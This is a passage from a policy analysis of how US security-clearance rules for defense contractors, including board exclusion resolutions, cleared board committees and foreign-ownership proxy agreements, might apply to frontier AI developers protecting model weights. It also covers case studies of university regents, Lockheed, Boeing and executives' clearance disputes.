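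DCSA's treatment of parent companies is probably the best available guide. If the agency will exclude a parent that elects a subsidiary's entire board, it has little reason to refuse the same treatment to a US trust or foundation whose only power is to elect directors, as long as the trust or foundation also gives up any say over security. The argument is weaker if the controller has other powers, such as a right to veto major decisions or to receive confidential information about the company's operations. These arrangements would also take time to assess. In its 2024 briefing, DCSA put about 20% of facility clearance cases in a separate track for companies that are complex or show signs of risk, and a developer with a controlling trust would surely be placed there.

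The government could also write a new rule, as it did for joint ventures. Joint ventures used to need their own facility clearances to perform classified contracts, but Section 1629 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 removed that requirement for certain ventures if every partner doing the classified work already held a clearance. The Department of the Air Force now requires these ventures to submit a security plan for each classified contract and to name the cleared partner and managers responsible for its security. A rule for trusts could similarly specify which trustees need clearances and which powers trustees would have to give up to avoid needing one.

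### When exclusion stops working

Exclusion works best when classified work is a separate part of the business. Suppose an AI developer earns nearly all its money from commercial products and has a small team adapting a model for a military customer. An excluded director can vote on prices, hiring and consumer products without affecting the military contract, and can leave the room when the board has to make a decision about it. The director gives up a small part of the job, and the board can truthfully sign the no-influence statement.

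In the protected-weights case, a board could still promise no access without much trouble, since directors have no need to copy the weights or log in to the servers that hold them. The no-influence statement would cause the difficulty. Adapted for this case, it would have to affirm that the excluded director's position gave them no power to harm the protection of the weights, and many of a board's most important decisions bear directly on that:

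- **Release.** Publishing the weights ends their secrecy permanently. Licensing them to a cloud company puts copies on machines that the developer does not control.
- **Security spending.** Guards, isolated networks and background checks compete with research and computing power for money, and the board approves the budget.
- **Data center sites.** The location of the machines affects who can physically reach them and which governments have power over them.
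- **A sale or merger.** Whoever buys the company gets the weights.

The Department of Defense manual already treats moves and sales as security matters for ordinary contractors. When a contractor that stores classified material moves, DCSA must visit the new site to check its safeguards. When a contractor proposes to sell assets that involve classified material or contracts, DCSA must process the buyer for a facility clearance. If nobody can protect the classified information before the sale closes, DCSA must invalidate the clearance and work with the agencies concerned to recover the information. If a law gave model weights similar protection, almost any expansion or sale of a frontier AI company would raise these questions.

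DCSA's handbook lists directors' typical duties, which gives some idea of what an excluded director could still do. Approving financial statements, paying dividends and overseeing share buybacks would mostly be safe, but recommending a merger would not. Choosing the chief executive is a borderline case. DCSA allows excluded directors of defense contractors to do it, but it might be less willing to allow it if the chief executive's main responsibility were the protected asset.

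A company could try to copy the arrangement for parent companies and delegate every decision about protecting weights to a committee of cleared directors. Such delegation has little effect on a parent with one small classified subsidiary. In a frontier AI company, the committee would control releases, security budgets, data center sites and any sale, and would therefore control most of the company's strategy. The excluded directors would keep their seats but have few important decisions left to make.

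Congress could reduce the problem by defining the protected interest narrowly. A law aimed only at theft might leave the full board free to publish or sell the weights, on the reasoning that an owner who must guard something against thieves can still choose to give it away. More directors could then be excluded. But excluded directors would still vote on the budget for guards and networks, so the law would also have to set a minimum level of security that no board could cut, or give the cleared directors control of that part of the budget.

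## How universities and nonprofit research institutes have excluded board members

Public universities provide the best record of boards excluding their members. Many of these universities do classified research, and because their boards generally meet in public, their exclusion resolutions appear in published agendas and minutes. Boards in Texas, Missouri, New Mexico and Kansas have similarly delegated their duties for classified work to a few cleared administrators and excluded most or all of their own members, who are usually called regents.

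### The Texas resolution

One such resolution is Item 2 of the University of Texas System Board of Regents' *Consent Agenda* (2026) for August, a list of 89 routine items that the board approves together. The resolution begins by naming ten officials, whom the regents call the Managerial Group. They include the chancellor, who runs the university system; the president and the head of research at the Austin campus; the facility security officer; the insider threat official; and the system's executive director of police. All ten have clearances or must apply for them.

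The regents authorize this group of ten officials to negotiate, sign and administer classified contracts. They also give the group "all of the Board's duties and responsibilities" for protecting classified information. This leaves the board little to decide about classified work except which officials will be in charge of it.

In the second half of the resolution, the board excludes all nine voting regents by name, along with the nonvoting student regents. It promises that none of them will have access and makes the no-influence statement about each one. No board member, including the chairman, Kevin Eltife, needs a clearance.

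The regents make this statement while keeping the power to choose the head of the cleared group. The University of Texas System Board of Regents' *Consent Agenda* (2025) for November again lists the classified resolution as item 2. It also lists, for the same regents to approve, a contract paying John Zerwas $975,000 a year as chancellor (item 3) and the contract of James Davis, the president of the Austin campus (item 20). They are the first two people named in the Managerial Group. DCSA has to agree to a list of key management personnel, so it presumably knows about the arrangement. Its handbook suggests that it does not count hiring the chief executive as harmful influence.

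### Cleared chairs and excluded chairs

Eltife's exclusion seems to conflict with the Defense Department's manual, which requires DCSA to clear a university's chair. Other universities differ on whether the chair can be excluded. The Montana Board of Regents' *Exclusion Resolution* (2026), drafted for a July meeting, excludes the chair and the state's governor, who belongs to the board by virtue of office. The University of Houston System Board of Regents' *Bylaws* require members to exclude themselves "both individually or collectively". Colbert (2015), in *Resolution Regarding Classified Information for the U.S. Department of Defense*, told Oregon State University's trustees that their chair had to obtain a clearance but the rest could be excluded instead.

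Missouri also has a cleared chair. The University of Missouri Board of Curators' *Minutes of the Board of Curators Meeting* (2026) record that in February the curators, Missouri's name for regents, adopted their resolution by nine votes to none, without discussion and in a batch with other items. Their cleared group has eight members: the system's president, six campus leaders, and the board's chair, Todd Graves. Three of the eight are responsible for protecting classified information under the Columbia campus's contracts, and four for the Kansas City campus's. Graves is in neither group, so administrators apparently do this work.

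The curators excluded the other eight members of their board and six senior officers, including the chief financial officer, the general counsel, and the vice president for information technology. They therefore affirmed that the chief financial officer holds no position that could harm the university's classified contracts. The University of California requires clearances for its general counsel and its chief compliance and audit officer, while Missouri excludes both.

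DCSA's handbook may explain part of the difference over chairs, because it makes a university chair's clearance depend on how much authority the trustees have. A chair whose board has delegated everything to do with classified work arguably has no relevant authority. But Missouri's board delegated just as much as Texas's and still has a cleared chair, so it is more likely that DCSA's local representatives have used their discretion differently. An AI company could not count on the Texas treatment, particularly since the handbook has no similar flexibility for the chair of an ordinary corporation.

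### Exclusion while a clearance is pending

The University of California, which holds facility clearances from both the Department of Energy and the Defense Department, requires the holders of certain posts to be cleared. The Board of Regents' *Regents Policy 1600* (2012) lists the governor, the lieutenant governor, the university's president, the chair of the board, the provost, and the two officers already mentioned. Anyone who takes up one of these posts without the required clearance is excluded until it is granted, and may not take part in any decision about protecting classified information during that time.

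That second restriction goes further than the NISPOM, which requires a board to affirm that an excluded person has no harmful influence but doesn't bar the person from particular decisions. It also gives the board a better basis for that affirmation, because it removes some of the post's power.

When Janet Reilly became chair in July 2024, the University of California Board of Regents (2024) considered a resolution, which its secretary called standard, to exclude her until she received a clearance. It would affirm that "as a consequence of this Resolution" she did not hold a position that could harm classified contracts. The board would make the no-influence statement true by adopting it, whereas the regulation uses that statement to describe a position as it already is. The chair still presides over the body that governs the whole university, so the restriction removes only part of the chair's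 influence.

The committee that reviewed the resolution met for five minutes and also dealt with executive pay ranges. Reilly, who was chairing the meeting, abstained.

Ordinary regents do not always abstain from votes on their own exclusion. The University of California Board of Regents' *Resolution to Exclude Regents from Access to Federal Classified Information* (2026), approved in July, excluded six regents by name, and five of them were among the 12 who voted for it. The NISPOM does not forbid this, and it may be unavoidable on a board that wants to exclude most of its members.

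At least one board has left out the no-influence statement. New Mexico State University's *15.65 Security Clearance (Department of Defense)*, last amended in 2018, says that regents will have no access, since their duties "as a policy-making body" do not require it, but it makes no promise about influence. The policy is older than the present regulation, but the Defense Department's 1995 manual already required the statement. The government may not have checked the wording strictly.

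### Keeping the list current

Because resolutions exclude people by name, boards have to revise them as their membership changes. The Texas regents adopted one in August 2025 and had a new version on the agenda of every regular meeting for the next year, in November, February, May and August. The last of these revisions changed one administrator's title and added a nonvoting student regent. The University of Missouri System's *Industrial Security Program* (2024) requires the curators to ratify their list at least once a year. New Mexico State's regents amended their policy seven times between 2010 and 2018.

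Montana has tried to avoid some of this work. The Montana Board of Regents' current draft, which follows its *Exclusion Resolution* (2021) and a 2024 version, makes all future board members subject to exclusion. The draft gives the student regent's name as "To be determined". The NISPOM requires the excluded person's name, so the general clause covering future members might not be enough by itself.

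Excluding a regent takes one line in a resolution that the board will probably pass without debate, so even frequent renewals are much less trouble than clearances. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Board of Regents resolutions allow continuation of top-secret research at KU, K-State* describes the weeks-long process that a new vice chancellor at the University of Kansas went through in 2015 to join the cleared group there. The process began with a 127-page questionnaire, which federal agents used to check the applicant's criminal, credit, employment and other records.

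### Why this works for universities

The Kansas regents oversaw very little classified research. In 2015 the University of Kansas had one classified Defense Department contract, on sensing technologies such as radar and sonar, and did all its classified work in a secure area of one building. Kansas State University had three contracts and was waiting for a fourth. The regents could make decisions about tuition, degrees and the demolition of dormitories without affecting these contracts.

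They also learned almost nothing about the research. Before giving the required annual report, Kirk Schulz, Kansas State's president, told them they would be "amazed at the lack of concrete content". When one regent asked about security, Schulz gave general examples, such as rooms where nobody may carry data in or out on a memory stick. A board can supervise a radar contract this way because it has little need to know more. If the contract goes badly, the university loses some research money and perhaps its clearance, but its other work continues.

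Excluding board members can work even when the classified work is large, as long as that work has its own organization. An older University of California policy text excluded classified Energy Department work at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories from monitoring by the university's central security program. The laboratories, which were among the country's main centers for nuclear weapons research, had their own security program that reported directly to the department.

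The Texas, Missouri and California records show that boards adopt the required wording and that exclusion is administratively easy. They are much weaker evidence that the no-influence statement is true, especially since the boards seem to have spent almost no time discussing it. If an excluded regent privately urged the chancellor to drop a classified contract, or to move its staff to other work, the resolution would not record it.

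### Research institutes

A nonprofit institute that works mainly for the government would be a harder test, because its trustees could not treat classified research as a sideline. RAND, which does a lot of research for the Defense Department, is an example. In April 2026 it announced the election of three trustees: Victoria Coleman, a national security and technology leader; William Downe, a financial executive; and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, a nuclear security expert (RAND, 2026). We can't tell from their backgrounds which of them, if any, the government has cleared for RAND's work. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because private institutes, unlike public universities, generally don't have to publish exclusion resolutions.

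If DCSA applies its usual rule for corporations, the chair of a nonprofit research institute needs a clearance, and the institute can exclude most other trustees. But when most of an institute's income comes from defense research, a vote on its budget or staff is much more likely to affect classified contracts. If the institutes' resolutions became public, they would be more useful to an AI company than the universities' resolutions are.

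### What an AI company's nonprofit parent would have to accept

A nonprofit parent, such as the foundation that appoints OpenAI's directors, would in one respect be easier to exclude than a university board. Regents govern the same institution that holds the clearance, while the parent would be a separate organization, and the manual already instructs DCSA to have most parents excluded. Members of the parent's board who also sat on the company's board would still need separate treatment, because their exclusion as directors of the nonprofit would not cover their powers as directors of the company.

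The harder condition of the Texas model is that the nonprofit would have to let cleared people decide how to negotiate, staff and carry out classified contracts, without reserving a right to intervene when it disliked a particular one. University regents have no particular reason to want a say over a radar contract, but a nonprofit whose purpose is to make AI safe might regard military and intelligence uses as some of the most important things for it to oversee.

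A nonprofit parent could probably still set general policy. New Mexico State's regents delegated authority over classified contracts to a cleared group on the condition that the group follow university policy. A nonprofit parent could likewise announce in advance that the company will not accept certain kinds of work, and leave the cleared managers to apply the policy. Changing the policy during a contract would be more difficult, because a new ban that forced the company to stop halfway would look very much like the harm that the no-influence statement rules out.

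The nonprofit would also have to accept knowing very little about the company's classified work. If it received reports like the ones in Kansas, it would learn how many classified contracts the company had and roughly what they concerned, but it could not judge whether a model was safe in a use it was not allowed to hear about. As a partial remedy, similar to Missouri's approach, one member of the nonprofit's board could hold a clearance and a need-to-know and follow the classified work. That member could not share the details with uncleared colleagues, who would have to trust one person's judgment on a subject they might consider central to their job.

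The university precedent also depends on keeping classified work separate from other work. That would be hard if the company served commercial and classified customers with the same models, because a decision to delay a model or change its training would affect both groups. For the same reason, the precedent would help little in the protected-weights case.

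## How boards of defense contractors divide cleared and uncleared directors

A single classified program may lose a large defense contractor close to a billion dollars, so its directors can't leave classified work to management, as university regents can with a radar contract that little else depends on. Lockheed Martin and Boeing give their classified business to a board committee whose members all hold clearances. The other directors keep their seats and votes, but the committee can tell uncleared directors only what the law allows. Contractors under foreign ownership face a much stricter system, in which the government approves some or all of the directors.

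### Committees of cleared directors

Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) requires the committee to have at least three members. All must hold suitable clearances and be independent under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, and one must also sit on the audit committee. Officers and employees cannot join. The board elects the members and can remove them at any time.

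The committee reviews the strategy, operations and finances of classified programs, the company's defenses against insiders and hackers, the security of its suppliers, and the results of government inspections. It also assesses how AI and other new technologies affect classified work. According to Lockheed Martin's *2026 Proxy Statement*, which is sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, the committee met three times in 2025 and the full board met six times. The full board keeps primary oversight of AI and cybersecurity, while the committee handles the classified side of both.

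The committee must report all its actions at the next board meeting, as far as classification allows. The board may then change what the committee has done, so an uncleared director could vote to reverse a decision without being allowed to know the reasons for it. If the board had excluded that director, this power would be hard to reconcile with the no-influence statement, unless the director abstained.

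In October 2026 the committee had four members: Heather Wilson, who chairs it, John Aquilino, John Donovan and Patricia Yarrington. James Taiclet, as chairman and chief executive, needs a clearance too, so at least five of the nine people nominated to the board that spring should have one. The proxy statement doesn't give the clearance status of the other four. One of them, the lead independent director Thomas Falk, is an ex officio member of every board committee, so either he has a clearance or his role on this committee is more limited than on the others.

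Yarrington also chairs the audit committee, and Donovan chairs the committee that sets executive pay, so the chairs of both committees can ask about classified programs.

Boeing's *Special Programs Committee Charter* (2024) is more flexible. It requires every member to have a clearance but only two to be independent, so an executive could serve. The committee may operate with fewer than three members if too few willing directors have the right clearances. It makes recommendations to the full board "in a manner consistent with the need to safeguard classified information", which leaves the committee to judge how much it can explain.

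Cleared directors need not all be former officials. Boeing's *Corporate Governance* page lists a former chief of naval operations among the directors, but the independent chair, who should also be cleared, used to run the chip company Qualcomm. The charter at Cubic, a smaller contractor, calls for reviews of classified programs with special "operational or reputational risks". Such reviews would suit an AI developer, whose staff and commercial customers might object to some military uses.

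Some programs have special access requirements, so a clearance alone does not let a director see everything. Under Lockheed's charter, the company will request access for the committee when the committee's duties require it. The committee has no obligation to keep continuous access to these programs, so it could know very little about one until a cost overrun or a security breach gave it a reason to ask.

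### What an uncleared director may know and must oversee

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, normally gives all directors the same access to information. Its Court of Chancery called that access "essentially unfettered" in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), and in *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000) it presumed that a director's request for information was valid. The law professor Andrew Verstein cites both cases in *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018), the fullest study of how security rules change boards. Delaware boards may form committees, and directors with a conflict may leave the room, but Verstein observes that the law does not ordinarily divide directors into classes and systematically keep one class uninformed.

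Federal secrecy rules bar an uncleared director from inspecting the company's classified records, and the director's rights under state law don't override them. The director can still inspect the company's other records, including unclassified information about classified programs, such as their cost.

The director's duty of oversight has no matching exception, but directors are hard to hold liable for breaching it. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. They are not liable for an honest mistake. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed customers, the same court required directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are "mission critical" to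 the company.

Some scholars want to bring national security under this duty. Slawotsky (2024), in *U.S. Corporate Director Responsibilities to Oversee National Security Threats*, argues that directors should treat national security as mission critical. Parella and Reyes (2026), in *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy*, trace modern security failures to boards that do not oversee their data supply chains. If courts accepted these arguments, directors would have to pay more attention to national security, the subject uncleared directors know least about.

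A cleared committee addresses the legal problem well. It is a reporting system, and Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's reports. An uncleared director who asks sensible questions and listens to the answers probably faces little risk of personal liability.

It does less to solve the practical problem that an uncleared director cannot check what the cleared committee says. Lockheed reported pretax losses of $1.6 billion for the second quarter of 2025, including $950 million on one classified aeronautics program, and its shares fell by almost 11% that day. In September a shareholder sued current and former executives and directors on the company's behalf, alleging among other things that they had failed to disclose a lack of internal controls for reviewing program requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of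 Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025).

These are only allegations, and Lockheed is a Maryland corporation, so the case will not settle Delaware law. But it illustrates the difficulty. An uncleared director could see the size of the loss but could not ask the engineers for a classified explanation, and might have to defend in court the oversight of a program they were forbidden to examine.

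At an AI developer, the facts that uncleared directors lack might concern safety instead of money. For example, a model might behave dangerously during a classified operation because of a flaw that its commercial version shares. The cleared directors would know that the commercial version needed attention, but they might not be able to tell their uncleared colleagues why.

### Directors whom the government approves

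When a foreign interest has power over a contractor, a committee chosen by the contractor's own board is often not enough. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* section sets out arrangements for reducing that power. DCSA or another responsible agency negotiates one of them with the contractor.

| Arrangement | The foreign interest's position | What changes on the board |
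|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director, or no other right to a seat | The board keeps its members and excludes the foreign shareholders from classified information and from influence over classified work |
| Security control agreement | A right to a seat, but no effective control | At least one cleared outside director joins |
| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | The owner keeps seats and a voice in the business, but not a majority |
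| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Cleared US citizens, approved by the government, cast the owner's votes |

A company under a special security agreement needs an additional government finding before it can see the most sensitive categories of information, such as nuclear weapons data. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't need that finding, so a contractor that wants the most secret work has a reason to choose one of these arrangements despite the greater loss of control.

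**Outside directors** are the government's main safeguard under the two middle arrangements. The owner nominates them, and DCSA must approve them. They must be US citizens living in the United States, hold clearances at the company's level, and have no previous involvement with the company or its owner. The owner cannot remove one without DCSA's approval. A former senior official interviewed by Verstein knew of no removals in five years.

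The foreign owner's representatives, called inside directors, may not see classified information, influence classified contracts, or chair the board. Verstein reports that the owner must choose people without clearances for these seats, even if it is willing to nominate a trusted American statesman who has one.

It is unclear to whom outside directors owe loyalty. A 2015 template agreement required them to act "in a manner believed to be in the U.S. national interest" and purported to override their state-law duties to shareholders. Taken literally, that would let a director ruin the company for a trivial gain in security. DCSA later took a milder view in *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), published under its former name, the Defense Security Service. Under that guidance, directors keep their duties to shareholders and "must be prepared to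 serve multiple masters". That is probably the safer reading, since it is doubtful that an agency's contract can cancel duties that state law imposes.

Companies under any of the ownership agreements must also have a permanent **government security committee**. It consists of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, together with the company's cleared officers or directors. The committee maintains the policies that protect classified information, checks that the company complies with its agreement, and meets with DCSA at least once a year. The facility security officer attends its meetings as principal adviser.

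A government security committee resembles Lockheed's committee, which the board created and whose decisions the board may revise. But a government security committee exists because of an agreement with the government, and it must keep the government informed about matters such as planned mergers and changes of senior officers. Verstein compares it to a "shadow board".

**Proxy holders** take over nearly all the owner's votes. They elect the directors, including themselves, and must not take instructions from the owner about the business. Under the sample agreement Verstein examined, the owner still had to approve mergers, dissolution and bankruptcy. It could dismiss a proxy holder only for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The remaining proxy holders chose the replacement, and the owner could veto at most three candidates. Even "strictly social contacts" between the owner and the company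 required a written report.

**Voting trusts** have much the same effect, but the owner transfers legal title to the shares to government-approved trustees, who vote them. The regulation still allows voting trusts, but Verstein found in 2018 that companies had practically stopped using them, partly because a tax reason for preferring them had disappeared.

In 2015, 393 companies had agreements of these kinds, not counting those that needed only a board resolution. The owner elected no directors at 76 of the 393, and government-approved members dominated the board at about nine in ten.

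### What government-approved boards cost and achieve

The best evidence of the cost is a failed sale. In 1992 LTV, a bankrupt industrial group, found a buyer for its missiles division in Thomson-CSF, which was majority-owned by the French government and offered $450 million. Thomson expected a special security agreement, which would have let it elect a few directors. The Pentagon pushed for a proxy agreement, which would have given Thomson none. Thomson wanted a say over the budget and the chief executive's pay, so it withdrew. The next best offer was $385 million.

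Verstein treats the gap, about 15% of the division's value, as a measure of what the lost control was worth. One bid is weak evidence, and he acknowledges that Thomson might have offered more than others because it hoped to pass American secrets to France. Still, an investor that gives up its directors will usually want to pay less.

The quality of the directors is another problem. People in the industry told Verstein about a retired senior officer who could not use a laptop, and about companies that thought of proxy holders as "lifetime appointments". Some outside directors sat on ten or more boards. To address such problems, the Defense Security Service planned to train directors, have boards evaluate them, withdraw approval from those who failed in their duties, and normally reject nominees who already served on more than three other boards. The regulation now requires the government to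 consider a nominee's other boards, but sets no numerical limit.

It can be hard to find people who are both trusted and competent. During the Second World War, the US government took over General Dyestuff, a chemical company with German ties, and removed most of its board, including the president, Ernst Halbach, whom officials accused of acting as a cover for the enemy. The replacements did not understand the business. The government soon brought Halbach back as a consultant, and he ended up running the company in practice and earning more than its chief executive. A government that filled an AI company's board with retired admirals could likewise end up depending on the founders it had excluded.

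The security benefits of these boards are uncertain. Inspectors gave their "commendable" rating to about 19% of contractors under foreign influence in 2014, compared with 17% of all defense facilities in 2012. But in a 2011 report, 1.7% of foreign-influenced companies were in the two lowest categories, compared with 0.7% of other contractors. The government also watches foreign-influenced companies more closely than others, so the boards may not be the main reason for their better results. BAE Systems, whose American business had such a board, withheld security audits related to the F-35 fighter from the government for two years, claiming that they were legally privileged.

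Verstein concludes that the government should use these boards less often but be free to use them at a wider range of companies, including American contractors with large foreign interests. He gives the example of Boeing, which then earned more than half its revenue abroad. His figures are about a decade old, but his argument that risk depends on more than shareholders' nationality applies equally to AI developers.

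### What an AI company could borrow

A cleared committee would be the least disruptive arrangement for an AI company. The chair and chief executive would need clearances anyway, and the board would have to find perhaps two or three independent directors who could also get them. It could then seek to exclude the other directors from access to classified information. A foundation, trust or founder that chooses the directors would keep that power, as long as some of them were US citizens whom the government would clear.

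The committee would also let the board check the chief executive's account of classified work, which exclusion alone cannot do. If the chief executive were the only cleared director, the others would have to accept that account. Lockheed's ban on executives ensures that some directors who don't work for the chief executive can question the staff and read the documents. An AI company would do better to copy that rule than Boeing's looser one, even if it took longer to fill the seats.

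Government-approved directors with no previous tie to an AI company may know little about its technology, because frontier AI is a small field in which many experts have worked for, advised or invested in the leading developers. The Defense Security Service was willing to consider nominees whose involvement was old or slight, and the same flexibility would help AI companies. The directors would still have to consider the national interest as well as the company's mission, and the two could conflict, for example over whether to supply a model for weapons.

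The effect of a proxy agreement would also depend on who controlled the company. A trust whose main power is to elect directors would lose almost all its power. A founder would lose the votes but keep the shares and most of their economic value, which might appeal to a founder who could not get a clearance or did not want one. The regulation offers proxy agreements only as a remedy for foreign ownership, but DCSA might accept something similar from an American founder who had to give up voting power to be excluded.

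A developer could limit the disruption by putting outside directors only on the board of a cleared subsidiary, leaving the parent's board unchanged. But a company under a proxy agreement or voting trust must be able to operate as a viable business independently of its owner. An AI subsidiary that relied on its parent for models, researchers and computing power would struggle to meet that standard. A special security agreement, which lets the owner keep some say in how the business is run, would be more realistic.

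Existing law does not impose any of these agreements on a developer free of foreign influence, and a board resolution may be enough for one whose foreign investors cannot elect directors. Congress could extend the agreements to the protected-weights case. Verstein expects contractors to pass much of the cost of these boards on to the government through higher prices, but a developer protecting its own weights might have no government contract to recover it through.

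Congress could also leave the directors in place and give the government a veto over particular decisions. When President Donald Trump approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025, the government received a "golden share", a special security that lets it block decisions such as plant closures. The *Harvard Law Review* article *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* calls it the first such share the U.S. government has held. *A Controlling Interest* (Pandya, 2026) treats government interests in boardrooms as part of an international "arms race" over the review of foreign investment. A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a lasting veto over major decisions, such as releasing model weights or selling the company, without requiring any director to hold a clearance.

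## Executives whose clearances were refused, limited or withdrawn

A company whose board structure meets DCSA's requirements may still lack a leader who satisfies the rule, because the government also decides whether each person may hold a clearance. The government can refuse a clearance, keep a cleared executive out of the most secret programs, or withdraw a clearance years after granting it. Officials have wide discretion in these decisions, and courts rarely examine their reasons.

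### How the government judges a person

Federal agencies apply a single set of criteria, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy for the whole government. The guidelines cover thirteen subjects, from allegiance to the United States to the misuse of computers. Four of these seem most likely to cause problems for a technology executive.

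| Subject | What can count against a person | What can count in the person's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Foreign relatives, associates or business interests that create a heightened risk of pressure or divided loyalty | Interests too small or routine to serve as pressure; deep ties to the United States; prompt reporting of contacts |
| Drugs | Illegal use, including any use while holding a clearance; refusing to commit to stopping | Use that was long ago or unlikely to recur; a signed promise to abstain that accepts loss of the clearance for any repeat |
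| Finances | Unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns, gambling losses, wealth with no known source | Causes beyond the person's control; repayment; proof that the wealth is lawful |
| Personal conduct | Lying or omitting facts on the questionnaire, a pattern of breaking rules, releasing an employer's confidential information | Correcting an omission before anyone points it out; conduct that was minor or long ago |

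A founder's fortune is no obstacle if its source is known. International business is more of a problem, because the guidelines treat a substantial interest in a foreign-operated company as something that could be used to pressure the person who holds it. An executive who had invested heavily abroad, or had close ties to a foreign government's investment fund, would have to explain why nobody could exploit those connections.

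Refusing to cooperate hurts an applicant's chances more than most of the facts an investigator might uncover. Someone who will not attend an interview, sign the required releases or answer lawful questions fully will normally be refused a clearance for that alone, and founders cannot negotiate these requirements.

Officials consider the "whole person", including how serious and recent the conduct was, whether anyone could use it for blackmail, and whether it is likely to happen again. But a single problem can be enough for a refusal, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". Officials can also approve someone with a warning about future conduct, or grant an exception when they think they can manage a specific risk.

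The guidelines also cover anyone in a "sensitive position", which is one whose holder could materially harm national security because of the nature of the position, with or without access to classified information. The reasoning resembles that of the no-influence statement, since both depend on the powers of a post. The category covers only positions within an agency or in support of one, so it doesn't include an AI company's ordinary commercial managers. In the protected-weights case, however, Congress could extend the category to those managers and have the government investigate a developer's leaders without first classifying the weights.

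### Appeals and the courts

A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can contest the decision under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). The government gives written reasons, the employee can answer them and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and either side can appeal. The company is not a party to the case and has to wait for the result, even if its facility clearance depends on it.

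Going to court afterwards is much harder because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan lost a laborer's job at a submarine refitting base in Washington State after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, could not review the substance of that denial. A clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and the Court thought an outside body was poorly placed to second-guess it. Courts usually presume that people can challenge what the government does to them, but that presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security", according to a passage quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

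Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that *Egan* was about what Congress had intended in a statute. But the opinion also discussed the president's constitutional powers, and officials have since cited it to claim almost unlimited control over foreign policy and classified documents.

Whether *Egan* also blocks constitutional claims is still disputed. Nobody has an enforceable right to a clearance, as FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* explains, but people do have rights against discrimination and punishment for their opinions. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly forbidden them. However, according to Goldberg's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal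 appeals court that hears many national security cases, had never entertained a constitutional challenge to an individual clearance decision, though several of its judges had shown interest in revisiting or clarifying the doctrine.

An executive who loses a clearance for ordinary reasons can make a meaningful appeal within the government but has very little chance of success outside it. Evidence of political retaliation strengthens the executive's argument, but a court may still refuse to hear it.

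### Elon Musk and SpaceX

Musk is the best-known example of a contractor's chief executive whose clearance became a problem. Much of the story comes from newspapers quoting unnamed officials and employees, rather than from what people have said or done on the record.

In September 2018 Musk smoked marijuana during a recorded interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. Marijuana was legal in California but illegal under federal law, which governs clearances. NASA announced a review of workplace safety at SpaceX and Boeing that autumn. Musk later said that he had agreed to three years of random drug tests at NASA's request, and that all had come back negative. In November 2024 two senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Jack Reed, asked the Justice Department and the Pentagon's inspector general to look into his reported conversations with President Vladimir Putin of Russia.

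The rest depends mainly on anonymous accounts. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that the Pentagon was reviewing Musk's clearance and that he had submitted a new questionnaire acknowledging the drug use. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he held a Top Secret clearance but lacked access to some of SpaceX's most secret government work. SpaceX's lawyers had reportedly advised against applying for higher access, because the application would raise questions about drugs and foreign contacts. The New York Times reported the same month that the Air Force had recently refused him such access. It also described three reviews, by the inspector general, the Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence office, of whether Musk and SpaceX had failed to report his meetings with foreign leaders and other details they were required to disclose.

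Musk held the highest level of clearance but, if the reports are right, did not have access to some of SpaceX's especially sensitive projects. SpaceX could still keep its facility clearance, because the NISPOM does not make a company's clearance depend on its chief executive's access to such programs.

That outcome may have suited both sides. In its stock market filing, SpaceX described Musk as the driving force behind its growth and warned that losing him could significantly disrupt management, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*. Government work brought in about a fifth of the company's revenue, and the government depended on SpaceX's rockets. Officials may hesitate to use their full powers against someone whose company they cannot easily replace, and the leading AI developers may soon be similarly hard to replace.

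### Presidential orders against SentinelOne and law firms

Musk's clearance raised familiar concerns about drugs and foreign contacts. In 2025 President Trump used clearances differently, ordering agencies to withdraw them from political opponents and their associates.

One of these opponents was Chris Krebs, who had led the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until Trump dismissed him in November 2020 for defending the integrity of that year's election. On April 9, 2025, when Krebs was an executive at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, Trump signed a memorandum that revoked any clearance Krebs held, ordered an investigation of his time in government, and suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne. The memorandum criticized Krebs's conduct in office, including his statements about the election, but didn't accuse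 his colleagues of mishandling anything.

SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, so the episode shows little about how a company that depended on classified work would cope. Krebs resigned a week later, saying that he wanted to fight the action outside the company. His case shows that the government can put pressure on an executive by suspending the clearances of their colleagues.

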